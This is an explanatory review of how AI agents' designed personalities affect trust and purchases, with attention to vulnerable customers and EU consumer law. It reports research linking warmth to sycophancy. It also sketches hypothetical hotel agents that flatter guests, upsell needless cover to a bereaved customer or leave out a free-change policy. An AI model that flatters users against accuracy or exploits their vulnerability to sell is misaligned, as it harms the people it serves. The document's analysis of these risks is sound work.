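# Psychological effects of AI agents with human-like personalities on vulnerable users in everyday transactions

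## Agents with personalities and why people respond to them socially

Companies now deal with many customers through software that converses in ordinary language, which they can give a cheerful, formal, chatty or blunt manner. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study how this manner affects what customers believe, buy, disclose and feel, and whether it affects some customers more than others.

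Suppose a guest wants to move a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday. One hotel's agent replies, "Of course, no trouble at all! I've moved your room to Saturday. There's a £15 change fee, I'm afraid, and your confirmation is on its way." Another hotel's agent replies, "Booking moved to Saturday. Change fee £15. Confirmation sent." Both replies contain the same information. If two otherwise similar guests feel differently about the fee, or one accepts an offer of late checkout more readily, the agent's manner is the likely cause.

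A conversational agent is software that communicates with people in ordinary language, by text or voice, and may also act for them, as both hotels' agents do when they change the booking. The word "agent" has no settled meaning in the industry. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found it applied to everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer support systems that work through many steps. They reserve it for software that can form plans to suit its situation. Much booking software would not meet that definition, but customers still react to its wording, so the broader sense is more useful for psychology.

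An everyday transaction is a routine dealing with a practical goal, such as buying, booking, banking, complaining or getting a reminder. Expressed personality means the traits an agent shows in its wording, tone and behaviour, whether or not anything underlies them. It is a feature of the design, whereas anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, make this distinction for robots and point out that either can occur without the other. People may see moodiness in a plain program or find a carefully friendly one impersonal.

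The hotel's agent also differs in purpose from a companion product such as Replika, a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) catalogues systems that imitate humans, and lists "serve" (providing a service) and "connect" (providing social or emotional support) as separate purposes. Users do not always keep to the intended purpose. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) notes that some people treat a chatbot as a tool and others turn to it for company, and that one person may respond differently at different times. People also choose to use a companion, whereas a bank's customers get whatever agent the bank provides.

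*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) refers to millions of people who use agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for tasks from travel planning to creative writing. This figure is rough and does not separate shopping and customer service from other uses.

### Describing a personality

Most researchers who study agents describe personality with the Big Five, a standard set of traits from psychology. The short definitions below follow Rahman and Desai, but the wordings for the hotel agent are invented.

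| Trait | What it covers | A reply that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curiosity, creativity | "Saturday is market day there, if you fancy something different." |
| Conscientiousness | Organisation, diligence | "I have checked the new date, the room type and the fee against your request." |
| Extraversion | Sociability, energy | "Saturday! Great choice, the place really comes alive!" |
| Agreeableness | Cooperation, warmth | "No trouble at all, plans change. Which day suits you best?" |
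| Neuroticism | Anxiety, distress | "Oh dear, I do hope nothing goes wrong with the new date." |

Researchers often reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability. An emotionally stable agent might say, "The change has gone through. You need do nothing more." Rahman and Desai explain that extraversion and agreeableness have received most of the attention because users notice them easily. In one set-up they describe, experimenters wrote extraverted, neutral and introverted scripts with identical information and varied only the length of the replies, the emojis, the exclamation marks and how much the chatbot disclosed about itself. Holding the information constant is harder for some traits than for others. The openness reply in the table mentions a market that the terse agent leaves out, so a guest might like that reply for the tip rather than the personality. Developers can now set all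 five traits at once through written instructions to the model.

Two broader impressions, warmth and competence, matter at least as much in a transaction. Warmth is the impression that the other party means well, and competence is the impression that it is capable. The terse hotel agent may seem just as competent as its rival but much less warm.

An early experiment shows that a computer's style can change how warm and competent people think it is, even when the content stays the same. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, used a personality test to sort 48 people into dominant and submissive types and gave each a computer to work with on a problem-solving task. The "dominant" computer made assertions, expressed high confidence and always went first, while the "submissive" one asked questions, expressed low confidence and went second. Both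 gave the same information, and the researchers had programmed every response in advance. On average, participants rated the two computers about equally for warmth and competence. But people whose own type matched the computer's rated it higher on both and were more satisfied with their own performance.

The evidence is weaker for the general claim that people prefer an agent like themselves. Rahman and Desai report later studies in which matching the agent's personality to the user's brought no benefit, or in which users preferred a personality unlike their own.

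### ELIZA and the "computers are social actors" findings

People attributed minds to programs long before anyone could design a program's personality with much precision. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's words. It scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", keep the words between them, and produce "What makes you think I hate you". The word "everybody" ranked above "I", because people who say "everybody" usually have a particular person in mind. If the program found no keyword, it could reply with a remark such as "Please go on".

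Weizenbaum had the program imitate the kind of psychotherapist who reflects a patient's statements back. This was a shrewd choice because a therapist who answers a remark about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" does not seem ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum concluded that people had themselves supplied the background knowledge and insight they found in the program. The hotel guest who hears regret in "I'm afraid" supplies the regret in the same way.

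Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he saw danger in how easily an "illusion of understanding" arises. Rahman and Desai retell the best-known case, in which his secretary asked to be left alone with the program even though she knew its limits. These accounts are anecdotes, and Weizenbaum did not report how many subjects were fooled. He himself asked what experimental design would make the observation rigorous.

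Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford ran experiments in the 1990s on how people respond to computers. Their thesis, "computers are social actors", holds that people apply social rules to computers despite knowing that they are machines. According to Fabes and colleagues, the main results were that users returned a computer's politeness, applied gender expectations to it and favoured a computer on their own "team", while denying that computers deserved such treatment. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) describes a study in which participants thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships and one with a male voice knew more about technical subjects.

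Nass argued that the brain evolved to respond to social signals immediately, without deliberation, because for most of human history only living things, mainly other people, behaved socially. People can therefore respond socially to a computer without believing that it has feelings, so his explanation differs from anthropomorphism in the sense of a conscious belief. Lombard and Xu treat the two as complementary, with one a mindless and the other a mindful route to the same behaviour. The distinction affects what researchers can learn by asking customers about their beliefs, because a customer who truthfully says that an agent is only software may still find it awkward to refuse its offer.

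Lombard and Xu rank faces, gaze, gestures and human-sounding voices among the strongest social signals. Language ranks lower because its effect depends on the wording. People respond more socially to informal, warm and self-referring language than to formal or cold language. A text-based agent therefore depends heavily on its phrasing, while a human-sounding voice is a strong signal even without friendly wording.

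### The politeness experiment and how to read it

In the founding study of this research, published in 1994, a computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated its performance on that same computer, and others on an identical machine in another room. People rate someone more kindly when that person asks them directly ("How did I do?") than when a third party asks. The students behaved as if this held for computers too, giving an average score of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other.

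Almost thirty years later, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both scored 5.7.

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets which version of the agent. The version is then the only systematic difference between the groups, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the version caused the difference. If customers chose between a warm and a terse agent, sociable customers might pick the warm one, and researchers could not separate the agent's effect from the effect of the customers' sociability.

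Effect size tells how large a difference is. A common measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 1994 figures imply a *d* of about 1.6, which is very large for an effect on politeness. Heyselaar's *d* was −0.03.

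A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. Researchers usually report the 95% interval, which comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Small samples give wide intervals, so the original result, with ten students in each group, has an interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.6. The interval in Heyselaar's replication runs from about −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out an effect as large as the one in 1994 but not a small one in either direction.

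Heyselaar infers that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, and expects chatbots to lose the effect as they become familiar. The data cannot support so broad a conclusion, because the desktop computer, following the original protocol, never used the word "I", never addressed the participant by name and expressed no emotion. Today's agents do all three. Heyselaar also concedes that participants used to cloud computing may have assumed the two machines were connected, and so may have been polite on both. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 1990s findings as fixed facts about human nature. So is a three-week study that Heyselaar cites, in which people rated a chatbot less likeable and less believable with each conversation. A reaction observed in a ten-minute experiment may fade as people use an agent for repeated bookings.

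### Why some people see more of a person than others do

People differ in how strongly they respond socially to agents, so these responses are not purely automatic. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) offers an explanation for these differences, tracing anthropomorphism to three causes.

One reason people respond socially to agents is that they know a great deal about humans and draw on that knowledge when something reminds them of a human. The warm hotel agent's phrasing does this more than the terse agent's. Another reason is the wish to understand and predict. A guest whose request keeps failing for no visible reason may start to wonder what the agent "wants", because motives are a familiar way to explain erratic behaviour. The third reason is the wish for company, which gives people who lack human contact a reason to see the agent as a person.

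The last of these implies that lonely people will anthropomorphise more than others. Some studies support this, but loneliness may not be the best predictor. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites earlier work in which people led to expect a lonely future attributed more mind to artificial agents. In the paper's trial, 183 adults spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Participants who agreed more strongly with statements such as "I want or need company right now" tended to anthropomorphise Replika more.

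People who have been lonely for a long time don't always want company. Guingrich and Graziano note that chronic loneliness can lead to distrust and withdrawal. Someone who has given up on company may not look for it in software either. They also cite a 2016 study in which anxiety about close relationships predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, but Fabes and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which lonelier people anthropomorphised chatbots more and trusted them more. That result and the one about the wish for company are both correlations. Even the trial randomised only who got the chatbot, not who wanted company, so some other trait could explain the link.

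The prediction is also limited to how much lonely customers see an agent as a person to begin with, and they might do so more than other customers with both the warm hotel agent and the terse one. It does not cover whether warm wording changes their behaviour more than other people's. Testing that requires an experiment that randomly assigns lonely and less lonely customers to one of the two agents and compares the size of the effect between the groups.

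## How a personality is put into an agent

A language model already has a characteristic manner before anyone writes a personality for it. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after this further training. The models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism afterward. Rahman and Desai found that several commercial models scored near the top of the scale for agreeableness and openness without special instructions. A hotel that doesn't specify a personality for its booking agent will therefore probably still get an agreeable one.

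Most companies that want a model to have a different manner write instructions, called a prompt, which the model receives before the customer's first message. The model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, and all the text so far, including the prompt, affects which words are likely to come next. As Rahman and Desai point out, most applications run on models whose owners do not let outsiders access the internal parameters, so a prompt is usually the only practical method.

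### Instructions in words

The simplest prompt is a role description, such as "You are a cheerful receptionist at a family-run hotel." The model fills in the rest of the character from patterns in its training text, which can add traits nobody asked for. Rahman and Desai cite studies in which models with assigned roles relied on stereotypes, such as by repeatedly linking women with creative jobs, and others in which some roles made toxic replies more common. Roles are also poorly suited to experiments, because a researcher who compares a cheerful receptionist with a stern night porter may change the character's apparent age, sex and class along with the cheerfulness.

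Trait adjectives give more control. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) extended a list of opposites that psychologists use to mark the Big Five, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, to 104 adjectives. They added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to produce nine levels of each trait. An agent at the lowest level of agreeableness is described as "extremely uncooperative", and one just above the middle as "a bit cooperative".

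They tested the prompts by having each model fill in a 300-item personality questionnaire. In eleven of the twelve models, the scores closely followed the requested levels, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80 (1 is a perfect match in order), but only the larger models clearly separated the lowest level from the highest. Traits the prompt did not mention stayed fairly stable. *SAC* (2025) extends this graded control to sixteen narrower traits.

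When Serapio-García and colleagues set all five traits at once, they tested only extreme levels. Rahman and Desai also wanted moderate personalities for the travel-planning agents in their experiment, so they developed Trait Modulation Keys, which set each trait to low, medium or high. Another study has since used the Keys with older adults. Each trait has a Personality Key, which describes the disposition, and a Style Cues Key, which lists ways of writing that express it. The style cues address a weakness of earlier prompts, which produced traits that appeared clearly in questionnaire answers but unevenly in other writing. Earlier research offered no ready-made adjectives for medium levels, so Rahman and Desai based those descriptions on research into how people with average or flexible traits behave.

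Rahman and Desai ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with all 243 combinations of five traits at three levels and had it answer a 20-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. They counted scores below 2.33 as low, scores above 3.67 as high and the rest as medium. The scores matched 1,122 of the 1,215 targets (243 combinations times five traits), or 92.3%. All 93 misses were at medium levels, and none fell more than half a point outside the intended band. There were 405 medium targets, so the Keys missed about 23% of them. The all-medium profile used in their experiment did better, with 180 matches out of 200 in repeated runs.

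### From prompt to reply

If the hotel wants an agent high in agreeableness, it can use Rahman and Desai's Personality Key for that setting, which describes the agent as "trustful, kind, considerate, and warm" and as trying to cooperate and help. The matching Style Cues Key has ten instructions, which include using phrases such as "no worries at all", thanking or praising the user when appropriate, softening suggestions, preferring "could" and "might" to absolute statements, and closing with encouragement. The hotel then adds its task instructions for checking availability, stating the fee and confirming the change.

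Suppose a guest asks to move a booking from Friday to Saturday. An agent following the Keys might reply: "No worries at all, and thanks for letting us know! I've moved your room to Saturday, and the change fee is £15. Perhaps we could arrange a late checkout too, if you'd like? Hope that helps!" The thanks, the "perhaps", the "we" and the closing line all come from the style instructions.

The reply breaks one of those instructions by stating the fee flatly. "There might be a £15 change fee" would fit the style better but would mislead the guest if the fee is fixed. Because style instructions can change the information as well as the tone, a careful developer would exempt prices and deadlines from them. The thanks raise a different problem, because a guest who prefers this agent may simply enjoy the compliments. Rahman and Desai acknowledge that praise, gratitude and flattery may accompany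 traits such as high agreeableness.

### Steering vectors

The model receives both the prompt and the customer's messages as text. If a customer tells a cheerful agent to "stop being so chirpy", the model has two conflicting instructions and may follow the newer one. This is a problem for experiments, because participants can change the personality they were randomly assigned.

Steering vectors avoid the problem by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's behaviour in a particular direction when software adds it to the activations. If *a* stands for the activations at one layer and *v* for the vector, the model continues its calculation from

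*a* + λ*v*

When the multiplier λ is zero, the model behaves as usual. Larger positive values strengthen the behaviour, and negative values push the model towards the opposite.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a steering vector for "relationship-seeking", which covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other reserved, so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made reserved ones more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a model with publicly available parameters, and used five doses from −1 to +1 in month-long trials.

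Kirk and colleagues simulated conversations to test whether users could override the vector. Partway through, the simulated user asked for a different style, for example by telling the agent to act more like a tool. Steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models given their style through a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points. Llama without the vector was about as easy to redirect as the prompted models, so the stability came from the vector, probably because the software keeps adding it whatever the user types. However, the test used doses of ±1.5, stronger than any in the trials, and models steered with milder doses may be easier to redirect.

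The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. On Kirk and colleagues' measure, it rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Warmer versions of the agent may therefore also have agreed with people more, and people's reactions could reflect either the warmth or the agreement.

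### Questionnaire answers, wording and conduct

Researchers can look for an agent's personality in its answers to a questionnaire about itself, in the wording of its replies, or in its conduct, such as granting a refund or giving way under pressure. Much of the evidence that prompts can give an agent a personality comes from questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves warned that a model that consistently gives agreeable answers might not behave agreeably in other tasks.

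Han and colleagues tested whether the traits twelve models reported on questionnaires predicted their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy task, the researchers recorded whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when the dilemma was repeated with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the links between questionnaire traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

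They then prompted the models to be agreeable and tested how well different measures detected the prompt. For questionnaire agreeableness, the regression coefficient was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by about 52. For sycophancy, the coefficient was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. Across three versions of the prompt, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so behaviour sometimes changed a little.

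This result may not carry over fully to current agents. Larger models tended to do somewhat better, and the largest Qwen model matched the human direction in 82% of cases. Han and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Kirk and colleagues' work gives another reason for caution, because they found that warmth and sycophancy rose together. However, they used a vector instead of a prompt, and they changed relationship-seeking, which is not the same as agreeableness. A developer can find out whether making an agent friendlier also makes it more compliant only by testing that agent.

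How an agent expresses its personality depends on the situation as well as the prompt. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, tested agents with identical trait prompts in small talk, a refund dispute, a joint decision and a conversation with someone in distress. Another language model then rated the personality visible in each dialogue. High and low versions of a trait differed clearly in small talk and the joint decision, but less clearly in the other two settings. Yet highly agreeable agents used more than twice as many positive-emotion words as disagreeable ones in all four settings, so an agent can keep its cheerful vocabulary in a dispute while its personality becomes harder to recognise.

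Han, Kwon and Gratch consider whether this variation is a failure of consistency or resembles the way people adapt, and they favour the second reading. A sociable person also behaves differently at a party and in an argument. Either way, a company may find that an agent that seems warm in a friendly demonstration comes across differently to a customer with a complaint.

In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared how people and AI agents behave in a dispute. They took 248 dialogues in which two people played a buyer and a seller arguing over a sports jersey, with a refund, negative reviews and an apology at stake. They then had pairs of agents argue the same case, using personality profiles drawn from the human data. Each side's score reflected how much it got of what it cared about. No Big Five trait significantly predicted the human participants'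 scores, but in all three models tested, more agreeable agents scored lower.

This shows that trait prompts can affect conduct, though not necessarily as the same traits would in people. The comparison is flawed, however, because Kwon and colleagues set agreeable agents to give the apology more weight, following a pattern in the human data, and the score depends on each side's priorities. Part of the link between agreeableness and the score may therefore come from the set-up. The human sample may also have been too small to reveal modest effects. Conduct also varied by model, as GPT-4o mini escalated arguments more readily, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to calm them.

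The agent's warm manner is therefore no evidence that the hotel guest is being treated fairly. A person's warmth can be a useful, if imperfect, clue to their intentions, but in an agent, one part of the prompt can produce the friendly apology for the £15 fee while another sets the refund policy. The friendly agent could fail to mention that guests may change one booking free of charge, while the terse one could volunteer it.

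Participants may not notice the personality set in the prompt, so experiments also need to have them rate the agent's traits. Before their trials, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate conversations on scales such as cold to warm and robot-like to human-like. The ratings rose steadily with the dose, and the replies remained coherent. Rahman and Desai instead used the model's own questionnaire answers to calculate how closely each agent matched its user, though they report that earlier researchers struggled to make a text chatbot seem convincingly introverted. If participants cannot tell an "introverted" agent from a neutral one, researchers cannot infer anything about the effect of introversion from finding that participants trust both equally.

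## What makes a user vulnerable

Consumer law and research ethics both give vulnerable people extra protection, but there is no agreement on what makes a person vulnerable. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* describes the traditional answer as a "class-based approach", which treats certain groups as inherently vulnerable. The usual groups are children, older people, disabled people and people in poverty.

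The bioethicist Florencia Luna rejects such labels. *A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics* explains that, in her view, particular conditions make people vulnerable, and treating vulnerability as part of someone's nature can itself do moral harm. She describes vulnerability as layers, which people can acquire and lose one at a time. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* defines a layer as a disposition to suffer harm in a specific context, which can come from the person (such as an illness) or from outside (such as a discriminatory policy). A "trigger" is whatever turns the disposition into actual harm. Some layers also have "cascading effects", which means they worsen other layers or create new ones.

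Two invented customers show how the accounts differ. Margaret is 75 and spent her career managing pension funds. Daniel is 40, and his wife died three weeks ago. Each books a hotel room through the same warm AI agent, which offers them £40 cancellation cover that neither needs.

On the group account, Margaret is vulnerable and Daniel is not, which is probably backwards for this purchase. On the layered account, Daniel has several layers of vulnerability. He is grieving and sleeping badly, and his wife used to handle the bills. A message of condolence followed by "Shall I add cover, just so you have one less worry?" could be the trigger. If he then loses track of his spending, debt may become a further layer. Most of these layers may be gone in a year. Margaret's expertise protects her here, but she could still miss the price if her hearing is poor and the agent speaks to her by phone.

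The group account still has practical advantages. A hotel may know Margaret's age from her booking, but it won't know about Daniel's wife unless he mentions her. The layered account can also expand until it covers everybody. *Types of vulnerability*, Business Companion's guidance for British businesses, warns that any consumer can become vulnerable and lists loneliness, illness and low income among the causes. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2021) go further and call digital vulnerability a universal state, because sellers hold the data and design the marketplace. That is a good reason to examine what sellers do, but not a way to decide which customers need help first.

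### Exposure, response, loss and recovery

"Vulnerable" can refer to four different things, and a customer may have any of them without the others:

- **Exposure:** the person deals with the agent more often or for longer, perhaps because the local bank branch has closed.
- **Response:** the same friendly wording changes this person's behaviour more than other people's.
- **Loss:** the same change in behaviour costs this person more.
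- **Recovery:** the person is less able to notice the mistake and put it right, for example by cancelling in time.

A simple formula shows how they combine. If *n* is the number of conversations in a year, Δ*p* the increase in the chance of buying that the agent's manner causes, *L* the cost of each purchase and *r* the share of that cost the customer gets back, then

expected yearly loss = *n* × Δ*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

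Suppose a warm manner raises the chance of buying unneeded cover from 20% to 30%. The first row below shows an ordinary customer, and each other row changes one component. All the figures are invented.

| Customer | Conversations | Rise in chance of buying | Cost per purchase | Share recovered | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10 points | £40 | 50% | £20 |
| More exposed | 20 | 10 points | £40 | 50% | £40 |
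| More responsive | 10 | 20 points | £40 | 50% | £40 |
| Larger loss | 10 | 10 points | £80 | 50% | £40 |
| No recovery | 10 | 10 points | £40 | 0% | £40 |

The last four customers lose the same amount, but they need different remedies. A plainer manner in the agent would help the responsive customer most, and an automatic refund would most help the one who never notices the charge. Because the components multiply, a customer with all four disadvantages would have an expected loss of £320, sixteen times that of the ordinary customer. The formula covers only money, and leaves out the loss of personal information, which is usually impossible to recover once given away.

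Even an identical response to the agent can do unequal harm. Suppose that Margaret has £800 a month left after essentials and another customer has £50, and that the warm manner raises both customers' chance of buying by ten points. The £40 cover takes 5% of Margaret's spare money and 80% of the other customer's. The difference in welfare may be larger still. One standard assumption in economics is that the benefit of money rises with its logarithm, so that each extra pound matters less to people who have more. Applied to what is left after essentials, it makes the other customer's loss about 31 times as bad as Margaret's:

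ln(50/10) / ln(800/760) ≈ 1.61 / 0.051 ≈ 31

A study that recorded only how many people bought the cover would find no difference between these two customers.

### What the law requires

Two European Union legal tests bear on these cases. One, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set four conditions for the prohibition to apply: someone markets, deploys or uses the system; the system exploits such a vulnerability; this materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to; and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A plausible causal link must connect the exploitation, the behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to a Commission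 official cited in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*.

The older test comes from the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). It normally judges a sales practice by its effect on the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. But if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable to it, under Article 5(3) a court considers its effect on the average member of that group.

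| What someone must show | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Directive, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vulnerability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation | Mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity |
| Effect on behaviour | A substantial distortion, as the aim or the effect | A likely decision that the person would not otherwise have made, because the practice appreciably impairs informed choice |
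| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None beyond the distorted decision |
| The company's state of mind | No intent needed, though foreseeability matters | The trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on the group |
| Fault in the practice | Exploitation of the vulnerability | A breach of professional diligence, or a misleading or aggressive practice |

Margaret's age alone does not establish that the AI Act protects her. The Act requires her susceptibility to be "due to" her age, and the Commission writes only that older people "might" have reduced cognitive capacities. If her judgement has not declined, there may be nothing for the agent to exploit. The Directive could still protect her, because a court would consider the average older customer rather than Margaret herself.

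Daniel's position is weaker. The Commission accepts that passing circumstances such as debt or temporary unemployment may count as a specific economic situation, but it excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them. It does not mention grief, although the same reasoning would seem to apply. Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the target is, might still protect Daniel, but only if the technique appreciably impairs his ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) has no such requirement, because the Commission assumes that the groups it protects already have a reduced capacity to do so.

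Neither customer is likely to suffer significant harm from a single £40 sale, but the Commission accepts that harm too slight to count for most people may be significant for a vulnerable group. Its example is an AI system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance or expensive medical treatments until they lose much of their savings.

The Directive's list of infirmity, age and credulity doesn't obviously include bereavement either. The Commission has tried to read the list flexibly, and its guidance calls vulnerability "dynamic and situational", according to the law firm Wiggin (2022). On 11 November 2026 the Commission published the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new Article 5(3) would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's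 judgement. The Directive already uses that phrase in its rules on aggressive selling. The new wording would probably cover Daniel, but Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about vulnerable users in particular has five premises:

1. An agent's expressed personality evokes a social response.
2. This response raises trust or attachment beyond what the agent merits.
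3. The added trust or attachment changes what people buy, disclose or do.
4. The change leaves them worse off.
5. The effect or the loss is larger for some groups than for others.

Each premise needs its own evidence. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text-based agents. The meta-analysis found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on social responses, including trust and behaviour, and that the effect varied with the type of cue and the task. This supports the first premise and part of the second and third.

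It does not show that the added trust is undeserved. If customers trusted a reliable agent too little at first, a friendlier manner could bring their trust closer to the right level. To test the second premise, researchers have to compare trust with how often the agent is right. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily harmful either, since a guest whom the warm agent persuades to take a late checkout may be glad of it. The AI Act's legal test requires evidence of harm as well as changed behaviour, whereas the Directive's can apply to a distorted decision that does not harm the customer.

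The first four premises would justify concern about customers in general. Only the fifth is about particular groups, and people often defend it with evidence that cannot support it.

### Why higher trust is not a larger effect

Suppose a survey finds that older customers trust a hotel's warm agent more than younger customers do. They may trust any agent more, including a terse one. That is a difference in starting level. Moderation means that the effect itself differs in size between groups:

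moderation = (warm − terse, older customers) − (warm − terse, younger customers)

The table gives invented average trust scores on a seven-point scale, with two possible results for the older customers.

| Customers | Terse agent | Warm agent | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Older, with a higher starting level | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Older, with moderation | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

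In both cases, older customers trust the warm agent more than younger ones do, so researchers could not distinguish the cases by surveying customers about that agent alone. The higher score, 5.5, comes from the case where warmth affects older customers no more than anyone else.

If older customers trust all agents more than other customers do, a terse agent will leave the same gap in trust as a warm one, and companies or regulators will have to protect them through the offers themselves or easier refunds. If the agent's manner affects older customers' trust more than other people's, changing it would help them more. High trust may also be deserved, in which case the customers with lower trust scores are making the mistake.

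Whether a trait moderates an effect can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. If a warm manner raises purchases from 10% to 20% in one group and from 40% to 50% in another, both groups rise by 10 percentage points, but purchases double in the first and grow by only a quarter in the second. Percentage points are the better measure of financial harm because they count the extra purchases. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever one shows a group difference.

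The fifth premise also does not require users to differ in how their trust responds to the agent. The customer with £50 to spare responded exactly as the customer with £800 did, but suffered far more. For some groups, the best evidence of vulnerability may therefore come from household budgets and refund records, even if their psychology is no different from that of other users.

### Does the label patronise?

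Margaret might reasonably resent a hotel that used her date of birth as a reason to switch her to a blander agent or make her confirm every purchase twice. *Shared decision making in mental health* similarly warns that, in research on mental illness, a rigid label can stigmatise people and lead to overprotection. When researchers exclude people from studies as too vulnerable, they learn little about how to protect them. Protection can also take away something useful. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys in which students with disabilities used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and understand texts.

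Defenders of the concept can reply that a bad purchase harms some people more than others, and that ignoring this helps sellers. Luna's layers let them say so without calling anyone incapable. Daniel is a competent adult having a terrible month, and a longer cancellation period would help him without implying that he is incompetent.

The layered reply has a drawback, because a company has to discover each customer's layers of vulnerability before it can adapt to them. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) warned of "real privacy costs" before the Commission published its proposal. A hotel agent that looks for signs of bereavement could use what it learns to sell as easily as to protect. The proposal would ban some profile-based pricing aimed at vulnerable consumers, but only where the trader knows of the vulnerability "with reasonable certainty".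 Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. This protects privacy, but the ban would not cover customers whose vulnerability the trader never learns about.

Protections that apply to everyone avoid much of this problem. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European federation of consumer groups, proposes redefining the "average consumer" to reflect that any consumer can be vulnerable online. If every guest could cancel the £40 cover within a month, Daniel would not have to tell the hotel about his wife, and Margaret would not have to prove that she understands insurance. But a right to cancel helps only people who notice the charge, so some customers would still need a reminder or an automatic refund.

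## Trust in agents that seem warm or human

The argument for concern starts from the claims that people respond socially to an agent's personality and that they then trust the agent more than it deserves. Experiments on adults in general provide evidence about both claims.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Mayer and colleagues (1995) defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, even if you cannot monitor or control them. This definition, from organisational psychology, is one of the most widely used. A hotel guest trusts the booking agent in this sense if she lets it cancel Friday's room before it has confirmed Saturday's.

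Trustworthiness is a property of the agent and depends on whether it is competent and works in the guest's interest. Reliance means acting on what the agent says. A guest may rely on an agent without trusting it much, perhaps because the phone queue is forty minutes long. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's reliability.

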